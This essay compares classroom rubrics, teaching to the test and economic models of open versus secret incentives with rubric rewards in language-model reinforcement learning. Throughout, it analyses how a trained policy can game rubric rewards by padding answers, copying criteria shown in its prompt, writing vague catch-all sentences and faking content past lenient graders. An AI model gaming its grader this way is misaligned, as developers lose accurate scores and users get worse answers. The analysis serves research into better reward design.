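A classroom rubric is usually a grid. Each row is a criterion, such as the use of evidence, and the columns describe weak, adequate and excellent work on that criterion. Teachers hand it out so that students can plan, check and revise their work.

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the group's 2023 meta-analysis of 54 comparisons from 21 studies. Students who had rubrics outperformed those who didn't by 0.45 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a rubric did better than about two thirds of the students without one. In the twelve studies that also measured performance beforehand, students with rubrics improved by 0.38 standard deviations more than the others.

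The results varied widely between studies, and some found no benefit. The researchers tested 11 possible explanations, including students' age and gender, the number of criteria and the number of sessions. None was significantly related to the size of the effect in the main analysis. In the smaller analysis of improvement, age and school level were related to the size of the effect, but in opposite directions.

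Jonsson and colleagues then looked closely at 15 of the better studies. In the successful ones, teachers explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students produced work, received feedback or assessed it themselves, and revised it. So the meta-analysis mostly measures the effect of a rubric combined with teaching, and is weaker evidence of what a student gains from only reading one.

It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit reflects real improvement. If teachers graded with the rubric they had shared, students could have raised their scores partly by covering the listed points. The 11 factors didn't include whether the final score came from the same rubric, or whether students could still see the rubric while doing the graded work. For language models, having the rubric in the prompt raises scores sharply even without training.

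### Criteria compliance

Royce Sadler and Harry Torrance think the explicit criteria in shared rubrics can do harm. Torrance argues that such criteria shift students' attention from learning to "criteria compliance," in which students do what the rubric requires and stop thinking for themselves.

Sadler objects to the criteria themselves because he thinks no list fixed in advance can fully capture how an experienced teacher judges an essay. The teacher judges it as a whole and notices qualities that matter in that essay. Sadler also doubts that students can understand a standard from a written description, and calls the attempt to convey it this way "fundamentally flawed." He wants students to learn what quality is by evaluating many real pieces of work.

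Panadero and Jonsson reviewed these criticisms in 2020 and argued that the criticisms rest mainly on anecdotes and personal experience. The positive average effect also counts against Sadler's strongest claim, since students who couldn't understand the criteria at all would be unlikely to benefit from them. But it doesn't answer Torrance's criticism, because students can earn a higher mark by complying with a list. Jonsson and colleagues accept that researchers have limited knowledge of the possible harms.

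Some evidence of those harms comes from Vermont, which in the early 1990s combined a shared rubric with a statewide assessment. Students collected their best mathematics work in portfolios, and teachers from other classes scored each piece on seven criteria. In *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, Stecher and Mitchell (1995) interviewed 20 fourth-grade teachers, who said the program had taught them a great deal about problem solving and that their students now spent much more time on it.

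The rubric also came to define problem solving for teachers. The seven problem-solving skills that teachers mentioned most often were all in the rubric, and teachers rejected otherwise useful problems if students' work on them couldn't be scored on all seven criteria. One teacher told the researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Another complained about a criterion that asked students to extend each solution to other situations, which people don't normally do when they solve a problem.

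Many teachers also gave students a similar but easier problem shortly before the one that would go into the portfolio. That is sensible teaching, but it makes the score harder to interpret because the student has already practiced much of what the problem was meant to test. Stecher and Mitchell had only the teachers' own accounts and didn't measure how much the students' learning had narrowed.

### Why both findings can be right

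Knowing the standard for a good solution leaves a student with more work than knowing the test question. Suppose a student knows that a good solution explains why each step is valid. On a new problem, the student still has to find and understand the steps, and the standard is a useful reminder to explain them. If the student instead knows that the test will ask for the area of a particular triangle, memorizing one number is enough.

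Jonsson and colleagues recommend rubrics that apply to several similar tasks over rubrics written for only one. On this view, a criterion is worth sharing if students will have to apply it again to work they haven't seen.

But a general standard doesn't prevent narrow preparation, as Vermont's experience suggests. Students can learn a stock sentence that satisfies "extends the solution to other situations," and teachers can choose only problems that suit the rubric. They have more reason to do this when the score has consequences. The studies of shared rubrics mostly concern feedback and revision, while the studies of inflated scores concern tests that could make a student repeat a year or a teacher lose a job. Some of the difference between their findings may therefore come from the stakes rather than from what students or teachers knew in advance.

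### From classrooms to models

The same differences apply to the rubrics that developers use in training.

| In a school | In training a policy | What remains to be worked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rubric that applies to every essay | A general standard in the prompt | The whole answer |
| A test that covers similar topics every year | Thousands of hidden rubrics that reward similar things | The answer, though its topics are predictable |
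| A leaked answer key | A mark scheme in the prompt | Whatever the key leaves out |

Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles are the closest match to a shared classroom rubric, because the policy had access to the scoring rule but still needed to solve each puzzle.

Training a policy with a hidden rubric is still somewhat like preparing students for a predictable test. Teachers in Jennings and Bearak's study could work out what to emphasize from earlier tests, and training similarly reinforces whatever earlier rubrics rewarded. The results can look like those in Texas. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the hidden-rubric policy improved on the kind of criteria used in training but got much worse on the physicians' consensus criteria.

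Putting the rubric in a model's prompt is like giving a student the answer key with the homework. The student gets high marks on the homework but learns less, and does badly in an exam without the key. This could explain why Zhou and colleagues' policy did worse on new questions after training with the full rubric always in its prompt than after training with the rubric hidden. Seeing the rubric inflates only the scores on the work it covers, which here are the training rewards. It inflates a benchmark score only if the model can also see the rubric during the test, for example by finding it online.

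Sadler's objection to fixed criteria applies to models whether or not they see the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges reversed their preference when they compared whole medical answers without the rubric, evidently because they were responding to qualities the rubric left out.

The comparison with schools is limited because scores affect students and models differently. A student who gets full marks for a padded essay can recognize the padding and decide to write a better essay next time. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the policy directly, whether or not the answer deserved it. The policy is also scored far more often than any student, so a behavior that earns even a small, accidental advantage can become consistent.

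Limited time also affects teachers and models differently. Test preparation takes class time away from other work, so teachers under pressure tend to leave things out. In Chicago, scores in mathematics and reading rose two to four times as much as those in science and social studies, which didn't count. A model can write a longer answer, so it tends to put too much in.

Some of the benefits of classroom rubrics may not carry over to models. Students can use a rubric to understand what a teacher wants, set goals and judge their own drafts, and the studies where rubrics helped gave students time to revise. Bi and colleagues' method comes closest to this, because the policy revises its best attempt. In most other methods that show the rubric, the policy reads the criteria before its only attempt, and every answer it writes counts toward the reward.

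## When announcing the criteria pays: models from economics

Economists have also asked whether people should know the rule that determines their reward. The answer depends on how hard the rewarded work is, how much of it the test covers, and what people can find out about a secret rule.

### A test that can't cover everything

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares testing to policing a long road with only enough patrols for a few stretches. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, they face a small chance of a fine everywhere. If that chance is enough to deter them, they keep to the limit on the whole road. If it isn't, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their locations, since drivers would at least slow down there.

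In its simplest form, the argument about tests has four premises:

- The test can cover only some of the topics in a subject.
- Every topic is equally worth knowing, and the school wants students to know as many as possible.
- A student studies a topic only if the expected reward is greater than the cost of learning it.
- A student earns credit for a tested topic only by knowing it.

Suppose a subject has 100 topics, the test covers 20, and a student earns 10 for each tested topic they know. If the school doesn't announce which topics are tested, each topic has a 20% chance of being on the test and is worth 2 on average. If the school announces them, the 20 tested topics are worth 10 each and the other 80 are worth nothing.

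| Cost of learning a topic | Topics studied, unannounced | Score | Topics studied, announced | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 100 | 20/20 | 20 | 20/20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0/20 | 20 | 20/20 |

Announcing the topics costs the fast learner 80 topics and gains the slow learner 20. More generally, let N be the number of topics, n the number tested, R the reward for each, and c the cost of learning one. Then:

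- hiding the topics is better if c < nR/N;
- announcing them is better if nR/N < c < R;
- the student studies nothing either way if c > R.

In a mixed class where everyone's cost is below R, let s be the share of students whose cost is below nR/N. The average student learns sN topics if the school hides the list and n if it announces the list, so hiding is better when s > n/N. In the example, that means more than a fifth of the class.

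The school could also keep the topics secret and get the slow learner to study all 100 by raising the reward above 15 or testing more than 30 topics, so Lazear's recommendation depends on the cost of monitoring as well as the cost of learning.

Announcing the topics also changes what the score means. The scores of 20/20 and 0/20 on a secret test reflect what the two students know, but when the test is announced, both get full marks while each knows only a fifth of the subject. Most of the slow learner's gain in score is therefore inflation, although that student has still learned more than with a secret test. Showing a model the rubric could likewise increase both score inflation and learning.

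The school can also announce only part of the information. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimize crime may do best with occasional intense surveillance, because concentrated enforcement can deter people whom thinly spread enforcement would not. A school can concentrate rewards in the same way by announcing a pool of 66 topics from which it will draw the 20. Each topic in the pool is worth 200/66, or about 3.03, so the slow learner studies all 66, more than three times as many as when the school announces the exact test.

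### Keeping the weights uncertain

Lazear's argument assumes that the test can cover only so much. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows that secrecy can help even when an employer measures every part of a job. The paper traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict which part the test would cover. In a modern example of gaming, *U.S. News* publishes the formula for its law school ranking, and some schools have cut full-time places to raise their students' median test score and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

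In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. One takes λ times as much effort as the other, and only the worker knows which. The employer wants a balance of both. If the employer pays the same rate for each, the worker does only the easier task. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would solve the problem, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because each worker would choose the one that pays more for the easier task and do only that task. This happens even if one task is only slightly easier.

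The remedy is to pay according to a coin toss whose result the worker doesn't know in advance. One task then earns β per unit of output and the other earns only kβ, where k is less than 1. A worker who dislikes risk will put some effort into both tasks, to avoid having worked only on the one that turns out to pay badly. The remaining gap between the effort on the cheap task and the effort on the costly one is

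gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The formula holds as long as the worker does some of both tasks. The table applies the model to a case where the costly task takes 20% more effort (λ = 1.2) and only the task chosen by the coin pays a bonus (β = 1, k = 0).

| Dislike of risk, r | Effort on cheap task | Effort on costly task |
| --- | --- | --- |
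| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

But the employer has to pay such a worker more to accept an uncertain wage. Ederer and colleagues prove that this expense outweighs the benefit of secrecy if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to do both tasks, or if the employer cares too little about balance. Secrecy is better when balance matters a lot and one of several other conditions holds. For instance, the two tasks may be almost equally hard for the worker, or the worker may dislike risk strongly while the employer measures performance accurately.

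A policy in training resembles the case in the first row of the table. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so it puts little pressure on the policy to hedge against an unlucky draw of criteria. This is only approximately true for GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Randomizing the criteria should therefore mostly add noise, as rubric dropout does.

Other parts of the model fit better. An ordinary rubric reward adds up points, as the employer's pay formula does, and the developer often doesn't know which criteria the policy will find easy to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that such a reward can lead a policy to favor easy items over the main clinical decision even when the rubric is hidden.

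Ederer and colleagues consider only simple pay formulas, because people find complicated ones hard to understand. They note that if an employer could use any formula, an open one could provide the same incentives as the coin toss at lower cost. Developers can use any formula in training. For example, they can give credit for a group of criteria only if an answer meets all of them, an approach that helped in that study. The case for using secrecy to balance effort is therefore weaker for a policy than for a worker.

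### When hiding a rule costs accuracy

Research on strategic classification studies people who change the data a decision rule uses to assess them, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to improve their credit scores. A bank that expects this can set a higher bar. Suppose applicants with a true score of 60 or more will repay, and anyone can easily raise the score the bank sees by up to 10 points. The bank sets the bar at 70. If the bar is public, everyone with a true score of at least 60 can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

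Now suppose the bank keeps the bar secret, and applicants guess 68. An applicant with a true score of 63 adds 5 points, one with a true score of 69 sees no need to add any, and the bank rejects both. Because the guess is two points too low, the bank rejects every creditworthy applicant with a true score between 60 and 70. If applicants guess 72 instead, the bank rejects only those between 60 and 62, who don't try because they think the bar is out of reach.

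Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price = error rate when applicants respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a lending website, to simulate how applicants would change their details after seeing other people's results. Hiding the decision rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In a simpler simulation, the increase leveled off at about 30 points even though applicants could estimate the rule almost perfectly, because so many of them had moved to a point just short of the cutoff.

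These losses occur because the bank sets its bar for applicants who know the rule, then hides the rule from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the bank could predict the applicants' guesses, it could again learn a suitable rule. They also show that the price of opacity can be negative, meaning that the bank makes fewer errors when it hides the rule.

Rubric writers don't usually raise their standards to offset gaming, so this result only partly applies to rubrics. But a secret rubric can also penalize a good answer for missing something the answer's writer could easily have added. In the feverish-child example, the concise answer C loses 3 points for omitting a warning about cold remedies that this parent doesn't need. A policy shown the rubric would add the warning, and the padded answer B would no longer rank above C. Showing the rubric would improve the grading here without improving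 the advice much.

Disclosure can also improve the rule. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that only correlate with being a good customer or employee from features that cause it. Once a firm publishes its rule, everyone can fake the correlated features that take little effort to fake, so the firm can no longer use them to tell people apart. It has to put more weight on the causal features, which gives people more reason to improve them. The firm can therefore gain from disclosure, provided that it adjusts the rule and that people can improve in ways that matter to it.

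GRPO makes part of this adjustment automatically, because a criterion that every answer in a group meets has no effect on the update. Showing the rubric could get a policy to meet a criterion in every answer sooner. But GRPO can't give weight to a fault that no criterion mentions, so a person or another model would still have to add a criterion about the cold bath.

### Secrets that wear out

The models of Lazear and of Ederer and colleagues concern a single test or contract, but a policy is scored on thousands of prompts. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models repeated decisions in which the rule can change each time. People who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule gets γ times the weight of the one that followed it.

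In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) in some situations, which is a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9. In other situations, the multiplier is the number of different starting profiles that people could make look identical. Shao and colleagues assume that some fixed rule would make no mistakes if people responded to it correctly. They don't estimate how often the worst case occurs, so their result is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show how much harm secrecy usually does.

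The weighted average describes a policy trained on hidden rubrics fairly well, because such a policy learns what past rubrics tended to reward. If a developer rewrites the criteria during training, the policy will take time to adjust to the new criteria. The policy also learns hidden general standards, which recur in many rubrics, faster than it learns the hidden contents of a mark scheme.

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, prove that releasing true but incomplete information about a decision rule can lead to more accurate decisions than releasing the whole rule. Partial information can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. For example, a technology company might tell job candidates which programming topics the interview will cover. The result is relevant to choosing which part of a rubric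 to show.

Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose the company will ask one question from one of ten topics, each with 20 possible questions, and passing is worth 100 to a candidate. A qualified candidate can review a whole topic at a cost of 20, while an unqualified one can only memorize answers, at a cost of 10 each.

| What the company announces | Qualified candidate | Unqualified candidate |
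| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Reviewing a topic is worth 10, so doesn't prepare | Memorizing an answer is worth 0.5, so doesn't prepare |
| The topic | Reviewing it is worth 100, so passes | Memorizing an answer is worth 5, so doesn't prepare |
| The question | Passes | Memorizes the answer and passes |

Announcing the topic but not the question is the only option that separates the two candidates. The topic resembles a general standard and the question resembles a mark scheme, which suggests showing a policy the general standard and hiding the mark scheme. This conclusion assumes that knowing the topic alone helps only people who can do the work. That assumption fails if a policy can satisfy the general standard with a stock phrase.

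### Applying the models to a policy

Unlike a student, a policy doesn't decide whether a topic is worth studying, so the closest equivalent to a student's effort is how rarely the policy already meets a criterion. A policy in the exploration bottleneck resembles Lazear's slow learner, but a developer can't get it to start learning by scaling up the rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the update unchanged.

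Announcing a test corresponds to putting the rubric in the prompt. But Lazear's slow learner still knows the 20 announced topics after the test, while a policy can copy a dose from the rubric in its prompt, earn the points, and learn nothing it can use without the rubric. The benefit of announcing the criteria therefore depends on whether the trained behavior carries over to prompts without them. It largely did not when Zhou and colleagues showed the full rubric throughout training.

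Lazear's students also can't fake knowledge, whereas a policy can write something that a lenient grader accepts. Suppose faking a topic takes the slow learner 0.5 units of effort, and the examiner accepts half of the fakes. If the school announces the test, honest learning yields 10 − 3 = 7 per tested topic and faking yields 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the student learns. If the test is secret, honest learning yields 2 − 3 = −1 per topic and faking yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the student fakes all 100 topics. If the examiner accepts 90% of the fakes, faking yields 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 per tested topic on the announced test, so the student fakes there too.

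In this example, announcing the criteria reduces faking when the grader is strict but not when it is lenient. A policy that can't see the rubric has a similar reason to write vague sentences that suit many possible criteria. If it can see the criterion, it can write the specific thing required. The comparison is loose because a policy has no fixed cost for honest work.

### Predictions and evidence

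Lazear's model predicts that showing the rubric will help weak models most, because more behaviors are hard for them. Weak models often gain a lot from rubric training, but testing this prediction requires knowing how much more they gain when the rubric is shown than when it is hidden. The table gives that difference in points for three methods that show the policy some criteria during training. Each method has its own tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

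| Method | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues' scaffolding | 6.9 (Qwen3-4B) | 7.8 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
| Hou and colleagues' selected criteria | 1.3 (Qwen3-4B) | 3.3 (Qwen3-14B) |
| Bi and colleagues' rewritten answers | 1.9 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 2.1 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

The stronger model gained slightly more in every row, which counts against the prediction. One possible reason is that a weak model can't meet some criteria even when it can read them. In Lazear's terms, its cost of meeting them is then above R, so announcing them doesn't help.

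The model does better at predicting which criteria to show. Help should matter most for behaviors the policy rarely produces. Hou and colleagues got better science results when they chose criteria based partly on how often the policy missed them than when they chose the most heavily weighted ones. Scaffolding also lost most of its advantage once the policy had learned from example answers.

Lazear's model also implies that a complete rubric is safe to show. If the test covers every topic, n = N and each topic is worth R whether or not the school announces it. Announcing a test that covers only some topics removes any reason to learn the others. For a policy, a complete rubric has to include the faults an answer should avoid, and the grader has to be strict, conditions that few real rubrics come close to meeting.

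No one has tested this prediction directly, but Zhou and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they deleted half the criteria and measured benchmark scores rather than gaming. As predicted, the incomplete rubric lowered the LLMEval-Med score more when the policy could see it. The scaffolded policy still scored about 4 points higher than the hidden-rubric one because it had started so far ahead.

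The prediction about strict and lenient graders remains untested. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak grader with a strong one, but only with hidden rubrics. A test would need four training runs, one for each combination of shown or hidden rubric and weak or strong grader, and would count undeserved credits in answers written without the rubric. If the example is a good guide, showing the rubric should reduce undeserved credit under the strong grader, and reduce it less or even increase it under the weak one. If half the prompts had criteria for faults such as the cold bath and half did not, the same four runs could also test whether a complete rubric is safe to show.
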